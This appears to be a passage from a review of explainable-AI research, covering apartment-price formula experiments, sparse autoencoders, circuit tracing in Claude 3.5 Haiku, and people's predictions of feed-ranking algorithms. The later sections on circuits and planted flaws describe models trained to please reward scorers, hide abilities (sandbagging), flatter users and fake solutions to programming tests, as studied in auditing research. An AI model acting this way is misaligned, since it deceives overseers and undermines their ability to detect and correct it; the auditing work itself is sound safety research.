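Few machine-learning systems can be explained as well as this one. A linear model's formula is its whole mechanism and applies to every apartment, so it is both sound and complete in Kulesza and colleagues' terms.

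### One apartment through the formula

The short formula in the materials of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

One of the test apartments had two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet. The formula gives $700,000 + $1,240,000 − $260,000 = $1,680,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.7 million. Forward simulation means predicting this figure before the screen shows it. Participants who could see the formula could calculate the figure, while the others had to guess it from the practice apartments.

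Readers can also use the formula to answer counterfactual questions. Without its second bathroom, the same apartment would have a predicted price of $1,330,000. The model's prediction for the actual apartment was close to its sale price of $1.7 million. But another test apartment of the same size, with only one bathroom, sold for $999,000, about $330,000 less than the model predicted.

For one of the strange layouts, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000. The apartment had no real sale price, but the researchers were confident that this figure was far too high. Anyone who works through the formula can see that the price would be $816,000 with one bathroom, so the model adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs.

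### Simulating, following and correcting the model

The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, in thousands of dollars.

| Measure | Two facts, formula shown | Eight facts, formula shown | Two facts, formula hidden | Eight facts, formula hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | – |
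| Gap between own estimate and the model's | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | – |
| Error in estimating the sale price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |

People who saw the short formula simulated the model best, as the researchers had predicted. The long formula didn't help. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, people who saw the long formula simulated the model less accurately than every other group, including those who saw no formula.

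The researchers had also predicted that people shown the short formula would follow their model more closely on ordinary apartments than people given the eight-fact model with its formula hidden, but they found no significant difference. Following the model more closely would have made people more accurate, because its rounded predictions were off by about $180,000 on average, while people who used it were off by more than $230,000. Having the model reduced people's errors by roughly $100,000, but seeing its formula did not reduce them further.

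People with the short formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. But they did not follow the model more, and the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

Seeing a formula made estimates worse for the apartment with three bathrooms, because people who saw one stayed closer to the model's inflated $1.5 million. Average estimates in the four groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. For the other strange apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw a formula estimated the sale price less accurately than people whose model's formula was hidden, and people with no model were the most accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the formula to help, though they had registered only that the groups would differ.

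New York prices could have confused people from elsewhere, so the second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all prices by ten to match typical American ones. This time the researchers predicted in advance that a visible formula would make large errors harder to correct, and for the three-bathroom apartment it did. The results for simulation and for following the model were much the same as before.

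### Why a visible formula could hide an error

A person whose estimate matches the model's may have moved toward the model or may have agreed with it from the start. To separate these cases, the third experiment asked 1,000 people to price all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and then to revise. The measure was

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

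Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25, because they moved a quarter of the way to the prediction. Again, the short formula did not make people follow the model more. But in this experiment, people who saw a formula corrected the model's large errors about as well as everyone else.

The researchers proposed two reasons for the change. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, each person's guess of the model's price stayed on the screen while they set their own. People shown the short formula had guessed the model's high price more accurately, so the number on their screen was higher. People without a formula guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Their less accurate mental model may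 have helped them set a better price for the apartment.

The other reason was information overload. With a formula on the screen, people may have overlooked the number of bathrooms, whereas people in the third experiment had already studied each apartment without a model to distract them.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by no longer asking participants to guess the model's prediction. It used only the short formula, shown or hidden, and half of the participants also saw a message that the apartment might be an outlier. The table shows people's average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

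| Apartment and message | Formula shown | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million), no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, with message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million), no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Showing the formula still did harm without the guess, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. The message helped both groups, and the difference between them was no longer significant, as the overload account predicts.

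The evidence isn't conclusive, though. For the smaller apartment, the gap shrank from about $110,000 to $50,000 but did not clearly vanish. A formula might also persuade people, because a price can look more reasonable once they see how it was calculated. A warning would counteract persuasion as well as overload. The researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so the experiment can't distinguish persuasion from overload. Either way, it makes sense to flag unusual cases and to ask operators for their own judgment before they see the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend both. They also suggest hiding the formula until someone asks for it, though they did not test that.

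The participants were members of the public who spent less than an hour on the task. An experienced broker might have noticed three bathrooms in a tiny apartment no matter what else was on the screen.

### What an explanation of the model leaves out

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a more general reason for results like these. They distinguish three things that a person might understand about a case X:

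- the task, f(X), which is the correct answer;
- the model, g(X), which is the model's answer;
- the model's error, z(X), which is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree.

A person has their own version of each, which depends on their intuitions about the task, such as knowing that a tumor shows up darker on a certain kind of scan.

Most methods compute an explanation from the model alone. Chen and colleagues' first theorem shows that such an explanation can help a person predict the model's answer before seeing it. Their second theorem covers a person who has already seen the answer. Once the case and the model are given, the explanation adds no information about the correct answer, so it cannot improve the person's understanding of the task or of the model's error unless they bring intuitions of their own. Without such intuitions, a person can do no better than accept the model's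 answer, so the two together cannot outperform the model alone.

Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category. But it can't tell whether the article is about sports.

Intuitions can make the same explanation useful. A person may know that the model relied on something irrelevant, or that it drew the wrong conclusion from something relevant, for example by treating more education as a sign that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation can occasionally teach a new intuition. One model treated the word "Chicago" as a clue that a hotel review was fake, which makes sense once one learns that people inventing a stay in Chicago tend to name the city and leave out details such as the street.

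The second theorem assumes that the model's answer is the best one it could give and that the explanation comes from the model alone. It wouldn't cover a note that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on "Chicago", because writing that note requires comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information.

The price experiments show that intuitions are not sufficient either. Most adults know that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment, and the formula made the model's mistake visible. The participants met the theorem's requirements, but those who saw the formula corrected the error less than those who did not.

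### An experiment that takes intuitions away

Chen and colleagues also tested how intuitions affect agreement with a model. They asked 242 people to judge from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone saw an invented model's prediction and which of the two features had influenced it more. For 106 of the participants, the features were labeled only "feature A" and "feature B", which gave them little basis for intuitions.

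People with the anonymous features agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. This shows that people without relevant knowledge tend to go along with a model. It doesn't show that intuitions led to better decisions, because the researchers had made half of the predictions run against common sense and the invented cases had no correct answers.

A second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation among the 70 people who believed that income rises with age and education, and that education matters more. When the model predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree, or a low income for an older person who had left school early, it sometimes cited education and sometimes age. Only education makes sense as the reason in either case. These participants agreed with the model 91% of the time when it cited education and 84% when it cited age.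 The predictions were identical, so the seven-point difference must come from the explanations. When the prediction contradicted their intuitions, agreement fell to about 25%, but they would probably have rejected those predictions even without an explanation.

### Rules compared with weights

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared formulas with decision trees as ways to summarize a model. They explained two small neural networks, each of which used six attributes. One classified wines as high or low in quality, and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. "Weights" gave a number to multiply each attribute by, as in the price formula, and "rules" gave a tree of yes-or-no thresholds. Both were simplified imitations of the network. The 340 participants in the main study saw weights, rules or a mixture of the two.

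Weights helped people most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes did not. One dataset of each type is limited evidence for a general pattern, but the result could help explain why earlier comparisons of rules and weights disagreed.

People's forward simulation was also significantly less accurate when they had to recall rules from memory than when they could read them. The researchers did not see this drop with weights. The difference matters for operators who study an explanation during training and then work without it.

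Counterfactual simulation, in which people had to change one attribute to flip the network's answer, was harder than forward simulation because it requires working backward. With the price formula, predicting an apartment's price takes one multiplication for each fact and a sum. To find how large a one-bathroom apartment must be for the model to price it at $1.7 million, a person has to solve the formula for size, which gives 1,610 square feet.

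How people used the weights also mattered. When the values were large, roughly calculating the total worked less well than judging by the attributes that counted most. Rawshan and colleagues asked people to predict and change the networks' answers, not to decide whether to trust them, so we can't conclude from the study that the better summary would lead to better decisions.

### The average effect on decisions

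Single experiments can mislead, so meta-analyses pool many of them. The newest, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). All the studies measured how often people chose correctly between two options. The meta-analysis excludes tests of how well people could simulate the model, and it doesn't cover price estimates.

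Haag found that people who had an AI system's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. But that gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves. People who had both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had predictions alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would add less than one point.

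Even that average may be too high. In the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant at the usual threshold. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for changes that would flip the answer, but these differences were not statistically significant.

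On average, explanations barely changed decision accuracy. Haag did not measure appropriate reliance, and we can't infer it from accuracy, because equally accurate people can rely on a model very differently, as the two radiologists who each got 90 films right did. The near-zero average rules out a large improvement in both following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but explanations may have improved one at the expense of the other.

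The average also leaves out explanations that people received only after finishing a task, for use on the next one, so it is weak evidence about explanations as training. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed 74 studies to see whether people and AI together do better than either does alone. It concludes that giving people explanations and telling them how their decisions turned out is a promising but understudied way to achieve this.

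*Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could either make a prediction themselves or hand the task to an AI system. Some first received an explanation of the system's overall logic. They became better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. A test of their mental model of the system could miss this improvement in self-assessment. These experts could also compare the explanation with what they knew about the task, unlike Chen and colleagues' alien.

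### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Another possible reason for the disappointing average is that it combines explanations that help people check an answer with explanations that don't. *Engaging with AI* (2025) summarizes research suggesting that people weigh the mental effort of evaluating an AI's advice against the likely benefit, and may accept the advice uncritically if evaluating it seems to take too much effort. If this is right, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than working out the answer from scratch.

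Suppose a program reads a sixty-page lease and reports that the tenant can leave with 30 days' notice. If it also cites clause 14, a property manager can read that clause in a minute. If the clause requires 90 days, she will catch the mistake without knowing anything about how the program works.

With the price formula, anyone can confirm within seconds that the model calculated $1,516,000 correctly, but the model always does its arithmetic correctly. To check whether the price is accurate, a person must know what such apartments sell for, and the formula doesn't help them find that out.

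Chen and colleagues' second theorem concerns the most that a perfectly rational reader could learn, and it ignores effort. They conclude that for tasks in which people already know the right answer, an explanation is of no use once the prediction is visible. In the lease example, the property manager could find the right answer in the lease, but it would take her an hour. The reference to clause 14 tells her nothing she couldn't have read for herself, but it is still useful because it saves her time.

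The price experiments offer some indirect support for this reply. The outlier message made a suspicious case easy to spot, and people then corrected the model more. Participants also received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra by checking carefully. But the experiments did not separately vary how much effort checking took, and the message may have worked simply by alerting people that something was wrong. A direct test would keep the task and the system's answers the same, give one group reasons that are quick to check and another group reasons that are slow to check, and count how many wrong answers each group accepts.

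An easy check can make an operator more confident in a wrong answer. If clause 31 of the lease overrides clause 14, a manager who is pointed to clause 14 and reads only that will accept a wrong answer with more confidence than before. Many operators can't check an answer this easily. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide what the patch is, and a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays.

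## Descriptions of features and circuits inside neural networks

People in the apartment experiments could read the model's whole mechanism in one line. Nobody can write such a line for a language model with billions of parameters, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability describe parts of its computation. They name the concepts active inside the model, trace how those concepts affect one another, and report what happened when they changed them. These descriptions help an operator only if she can use them to predict something, whether or not mechanism is the right goal, which is disputed.

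### Features and their labels

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Many neurons, which each produce one of these numbers, respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers. Researchers call these directions features, although "feature" can also mean a fact given to the model as input, such as an apartment's floor area.

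To find features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations, h, into a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

ĥ = b + Dz.

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, each entry of z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and give a common training objective, which is to minimize the average of

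‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features).

The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding, the penalty rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the objective rewards features that people can understand. (The network that Spišák and colleagues added to a recommender is a sparse autoencoder too.)

After a feature is found, a language model usually reads passages on which it is active and writes a short label, such as "Texas". To score the label, a model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and researchers check how well the predictions correlate with the real activity. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that such a label is based only on when the feature is active, not on how it affects the output.

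### Paths between features

To trace those effects, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a "replacement model", in which features take over the work of the original model's neurons. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

A later feature adds up the contributions it receives and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, "Texas" contributes 3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", "capital" contributes 2, and the threshold is 4. Neither contribution passes the threshold alone, but their total of 5 does, so the feature becomes active.

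An attribution graph maps all these contributions, and a circuit is a set of paths through the graph that produces some behavior. Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues use a program to remove the weak ones, which cuts the number of features about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections can remain, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a diagram with a few boxes.

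The graph describes the replacement model, not the original model that people use. In a test on a small language model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original for only half of the prompts. For any single prompt, the researchers add corrections that force the outputs to match exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. To check this, they suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

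### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". Their diagram has three steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
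2. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin", and the model writes it.

They then tested the diagram on the original model.

| What the researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Suppressed the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppressed the features for naming a capital | It wrote words that are not capitals |
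| Replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland | It wrote "Sacramento" |

Replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer to Sacramento, which is the best evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step. This should not have happened if it had only memorized that "Dallas" goes with "Austin". But the graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model also uses a memorized shortcut.

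### What an operator could predict from this circuit

The people who used this circuit were specialists at the company that built the model. An operator who reads the diagram and has to predict the answer for Houston will predict Austin, but she would have predicted that without the diagram, because she would expect a correct answer.

The diagram is more useful for predicting what kind of mistake the model makes. If the model places Portland in Maine when the user means the one in Oregon, it will probably answer "Augusta", the capital of the wrong state, rather than a random city. An operator who knows this can check the state first. The diagram doesn't show her which cities the model misplaces. A list of its answers for 200 cities would help her more with that.

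A harder prompt might first say that, in a certain novel, Dallas is a city in California. The two-step route, from city to state to capital, could now lead to Sacramento, while the shortcut from Dallas still leads to Austin. The graph shows how strong each route was for the original prompt, but not which would determine the answer to the new one. Someone would have to run the new prompt to find out, and its output would give the operator the answer without a graph.

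An operator also can't count on getting a diagram. Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. In their study of rhyming couplets, which Friedman and Duede discuss, they found features for a planned final word in only about half of the poems. For the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their tools had missed the plan.

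The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group" after the N. In the graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer, "DAG", probably because it mainly affects what the model attends to. This is a serious gap for the property manager with the sixty-page lease, because a graph might show her that the 30 days came from clause 14, but not why the model attended to that clause and not to clause 31.

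### More than one circuit can fit

The shortcut in the Dallas example is typical. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated. In one case, they studied a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from the programs that rate its answers, which supposedly give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for seeking high scores contributed only weakly to this answer, while stronger routes ran from ordinary cooking features straight to "chocolate". Yet suppressing the features for seeking high scores changed the answer to "vegetables".

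"It is trying to please the scorers" and "it has a habit of mentioning chocolate" are both partly right. If developers removed the goal of pleasing the scorers, an operator who had heard only the first explanation might expect the mentions of chocolate to stop, while one who had heard only the second would expect them to continue. The experiment supports the first prediction for this one question, but it doesn't show what would happen with other recipes.

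Successful interventions can even suggest that a model uses a route it never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case of this kind, which a simplified example illustrates. Suppose a network that names state capitals contains two numbers. One is +1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the other number, but it is always 0 in normal use, and the network gets the state from somewhere else. An experimenter who doesn't know this takes the sum of the two numbers to be the "state feature". On a Texas prompt, she lowers the sum from +1 to −1 by subtracting 1 from each number. The unread number becomes 0, which has no effect. The other becomes −1, and the answer changes to Sacramento because later layers now receive a signal that they never receive in normal use.

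A researcher may also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model doesn't use a route when it does. This can happen when two routes can each produce the answer, because suppressing only one of them doesn't change it. The replacement of Texas with California is better evidence than either of these cases, because Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before they saw the results and checked several different changes. But it shows only what the model does on a handful of similar prompts.

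### People predicting what activates part of an image model

Most of the direct tests with people concern image classifiers. Those from before 2025 are dated, and they tested single units (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern across an image) rather than features from sparse autoencoders. But they asked people to make predictions that could be scored as right or wrong, which too few studies do.

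In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. Each person saw photographs as explanations in some trials and synthetic images in others. A program makes a synthetic image by adjusting a picture until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. Many researchers thought synthetic images would isolate the feature the unit responds to, whereas photographs also contain irrelevant details.

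*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested 323 crowd workers and two experts on a counterfactual task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and predicted which copy would activate a given unit more.

| Images shown as an explanation | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
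|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | About 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | About 67% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tasks. People did better with plain photographs than with the specialists' synthetic images in the easier task, and no worse in the harder one. Explanations of any kind raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points over the covered copies alone. In the 2020 study, specialists did no better than lay people.

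The 92% also depended on extreme examples. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports results for the easier task on nine models, where more than 1,900 crowd workers scored about 80% with photographs. The new photographs in that test were among those that activated the unit most and least in a large collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. People had learned how a unit responds to extreme images, which are a small share of the images an operator sees.

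Later work improved both the images and the tests. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the covering task in which 174 online participants did better with a newer kind of synthetic image than with the older kind. This result is a reason not to dismiss synthetic images altogether. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the easier task. They replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit, and people still scored 60% for one model and 53.6% for another. Participants could rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the images that did not activate the unit.

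Colin and colleagues closed this loophole by asking people to click on the part of a new image where a feature would be active. They analyzed data from 377 lay participants, using features that sparse autoencoders extracted from six models. On a scale where chance is 50, people scored 86 for a model trained on labeled photographs, but 71 to 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about those from DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score, so people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand a feature.

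None of these participants operated an image classifier or had to predict its final answer. Someone could score 100% on questions about a unit that detects dog ears and still not know which photographs the classifier would get wrong.

### Labels that fit only some of the cases

With language models, people usually get a label in words instead of a set of images. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares plain-language labels with short structured patterns for 12 features of GPT-2, an early language model. People who read the patterns did as well or better on nine of the features when they had to show what would activate each feature. The plain-language labels were accurate, but they often included extra details that misled people. One feature was active on variants of "expected to", but its label also covered anticipation and predictions about the future. A reader could easily conclude that "she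 will probably arrive tomorrow" would activate it.

Other labels are too narrow. Ronge and colleagues studied features from Llama 3.1, an open model, and the title of their paper refers to a coffee feature that also responds to coffins. An operator who used this feature to count customers' questions about coffee would also count some that mention coffins. The researchers also had trouble telling apart features with similar themes, and found that the effect of strengthening a feature varied with the layer, the context and how much they strengthened it.

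A feature can also stay inactive when its concept is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how a specialized feature can activate in place of a broader one on some inputs. If a feature for ibuprofen activated in place of a feature for medication, a hospital that monitored only the medication feature would miss questions about ibuprofen.

A label can score well and still have these problems. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which features from networks with randomized settings scored similarly to those from trained networks in several tests. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Correctly predicting whether the feature activates in new cases is better evidence, especially for near misses such as coffins. Operators would need to see these test results beside each label.

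### A model that reads the labels

Labels that tell people what a language model will do should help them predict how an edit to the prompt changes its answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, with another model as the reader. They first collected surprising behaviors from ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30.

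The reader, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some conditions it could also consult labels from a sparse autoencoder, or one of two other tools that describe activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions or those of models from OpenAI and Google.

The reader used the tools, which sometimes helped but about as often misled it or left out the relevant information. Karvonen and colleagues also checked how often one tool's descriptions stated that one thing caused another. The descriptions did so for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. They usually mentioned both the cause and the effect, such as the program's "max" and "min" and the wrong range, but not the connection between them.

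A circuit is supposed to supply that connection, but the experiment did not include circuits. The reader was also not allowed to change anything inside the model, since that would come close to running the edit. The result is therefore stronger evidence against lists of labels than against mechanistic explanation in general. It also doesn't show how the labels would affect people. Claude may already infer most of what the labels could add from the conversation, while a human operator might gain more from them or be misled more often.

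### Searching for planted flaws

Developers also use internal tools to search for unknown problems. To test the tools, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it. The people who have tried this are specialists with days or weeks to spend, and their results are mixed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a planted objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder one, in which a small team had to identify which of five models hid their abilities. The team judged only one of the five correctly with prompts and internal probes, and two once it could also retrain the models.

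Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with Claude Haiku 4.5 so they could repeat the search thousands of times. Haiku investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes. It made ten guesses after each search, and the search succeeded if one of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals. This tool used a helper model to write many varied openings of texts for the investigated model to continue. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall.

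Sparse autoencoder labels did help in one case, with models that were skeptical of AI regulation. For one version of these models, the investigator found the skepticism in 1 of 16 searches by conversation and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose labels pointed it toward questions about government. But with two tools that only used prompts, it found the skepticism in 15 of 16.

In another case, the labels referred to programming contests. This was a good clue because the model tended to fake solutions to programming tests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the behavior. People using Kieras and Bovair's control panel made a similar mistake when they tried the second accumulator despite having the layout in front of them.

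These exercises may exaggerate how useful internal tools are, because researchers plant the flaws with narrow extra training, which can leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. The three kinds of tool that failed to help the reader in Karvonen and colleagues' study had each helped in at least one earlier search for a planted flaw.

### Circuits for people who are not specialists

A few projects try to make these descriptions usable by others. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application that displays circuits and uses a second model to explain the diagrams in plain language. People who tried it preferred interactive displays to static ones. Their comprehension scores did not correlate significantly with their previous experience of language models, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the explanations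 helped beginners. They may be right, but the lack of a significant correlation doesn't show that beginners understood as much as experienced users. Someone could also fully understand a diagram of the Dallas circuit and still be unable to predict the model's next answer.

The setting in *Neural Transparency* (2025) is closer to an operator's work. Online participants wrote instructions for a chatbot, and some saw a forecast of its personality, calculated from the model's activations, before they talked to it. People can use this forecast without knowing about any features or circuits.

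No published study appears to have tested whether circuit descriptions help operators without specialist training predict a system's behavior, catch its errors or make better decisions. *PatchLens* (2026), which introduces another tool for non-experts, also notes that earlier research had not addressed whether non-experts can use mechanistic explanations productively. A simple first study could use the Dallas circuit. One group could receive the diagram and another a list of the model's answers for cities it gets right and wrong. Both groups could then predict its answers for new cities, including several that share a name with a city in another state.

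## Learning a system from its behavior and from descriptions of its errors

Most operators learn what a system does by working with it, and sometimes a developer also tells them where it tends to go wrong. People can learn to predict some very complicated systems this way without learning how those systems work.

### Guessing the rule behind a feed

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people can learn from behavior alone. The researchers showed 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. They did not tell participants what the algorithm did. Participants studied the feed for at least a minute, with high-ranked posts at the top and low-ranked ones at the bottom, and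 could ask for more examples.

Participants then took a forward-simulation test, choosing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They practiced on ten pairs with feedback and answered thirty more without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. One post in each pair came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth, so the test covered only clear cases.

Popowski and colleagues argue that people build a mental model in three steps. They notice what the system responds to, combine what they noticed into an idea, and apply that idea to new cases. An algorithm must meet one criterion for each step:

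- It is available if the concept behind it readily comes to mind when people see its output.
- It is compact if people can treat that concept as a single idea. Several features can form one idea, as when people think of likes, replies and views together as "engagement".
- It is aligned if people who apply the concept get the same answers as the algorithm.

All three criteria depend on the audience. A program that distinguishes crows from ravens uses a concept available to birdwatchers but not to most other people. Popowski and colleagues classified their algorithms assuming an audience of Americans with some experience of social media.

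| How the algorithm ranks posts | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest share of commas among punctuation marks | No | Yes | Yes |
| (Likes − 20 × retweets) ÷ views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most likes, but with some posts moved at random | Yes | Yes | No |

The third algorithm uses only numbers that appear on every post, but it is hard to guess because it combines them in a way that matches no familiar idea. A post with 500 likes, 20 retweets and 10,000 views scores (500 − 20 × 20) ÷ 10,000 = 0.01. A post with 90 likes, one retweet and 1,000 views scores (90 − 20 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.07, so it ranks higher.

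### Accuracy with and without the three criteria

People were right 85% of the time about algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time about the rest. They were right 79.6% of the time about even the hardest algorithm that met all three, and 61.6% of the time about the easiest one that did not.

To test whether all three criteria had to hold together, Popowski and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model of the odds of a correct answer. Leaving out adjustments for individual participants and recruitment sites, it has the form

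log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁A + b₂C + b₃L + b₄AC + b₅AL + b₆CL + b₇ACL.

A, C and L are 1 if the algorithm is available, compact and aligned, respectively, and 0 if not. The last term is therefore nonzero only when all three criteria hold. Its coefficient was 1.826, which multiplies the odds by about 6.2, beyond the effects of the other terms. None of the other criteria or pairs of criteria had a statistically significant effect.

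This is good evidence that the combination matters, but weaker evidence that meeting one or two criteria is useless. The estimates for pairs were imprecise enough that the experiment could have missed a pair that nearly doubled the odds. People also did somewhat better than chance with two algorithms that failed a criterion, the ranking by likes with random changes and the ranking by how much posts mentioned time. Popowski and colleagues concede that people tolerate a fair amount of misalignment.

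The researchers also asked participants to describe the rule. Of the 133 people who got it completely or mostly right, 125 had seen an algorithm that met all three criteria. Popowski and colleagues report that this was 61% of the people who saw such algorithms, but there were five of these algorithms with about 50 people each, which makes it closer to half. Less than 1% of the people who saw the other algorithms found the rule. People whose description was perfect predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, while those whose description was completely wrong predicted 55%. People therefore had more trouble finding the rule than applying it.

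Of the participants whose algorithm did not depend on engagement, 44% thought it did. When practice questions contradicted a simple theory, more than 50 participants added features to it without specifying how the features combined. One participant's theory grew to include replies, retweets, likes and the time of posting. Such a theory is hard to disprove but predicts little, because some combination of its features will fit almost any ranking.

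### Why a language model was easier to predict than commas

One of the algorithms that met all three criteria used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to rank posts by how factual they were. People predicted this ranking with an accuracy of about 80% or more, even though nobody could follow the model's computation. Another algorithm ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. That takes only a few lines of code, but people's accuracy in predicting the ranking was less than about 60%.

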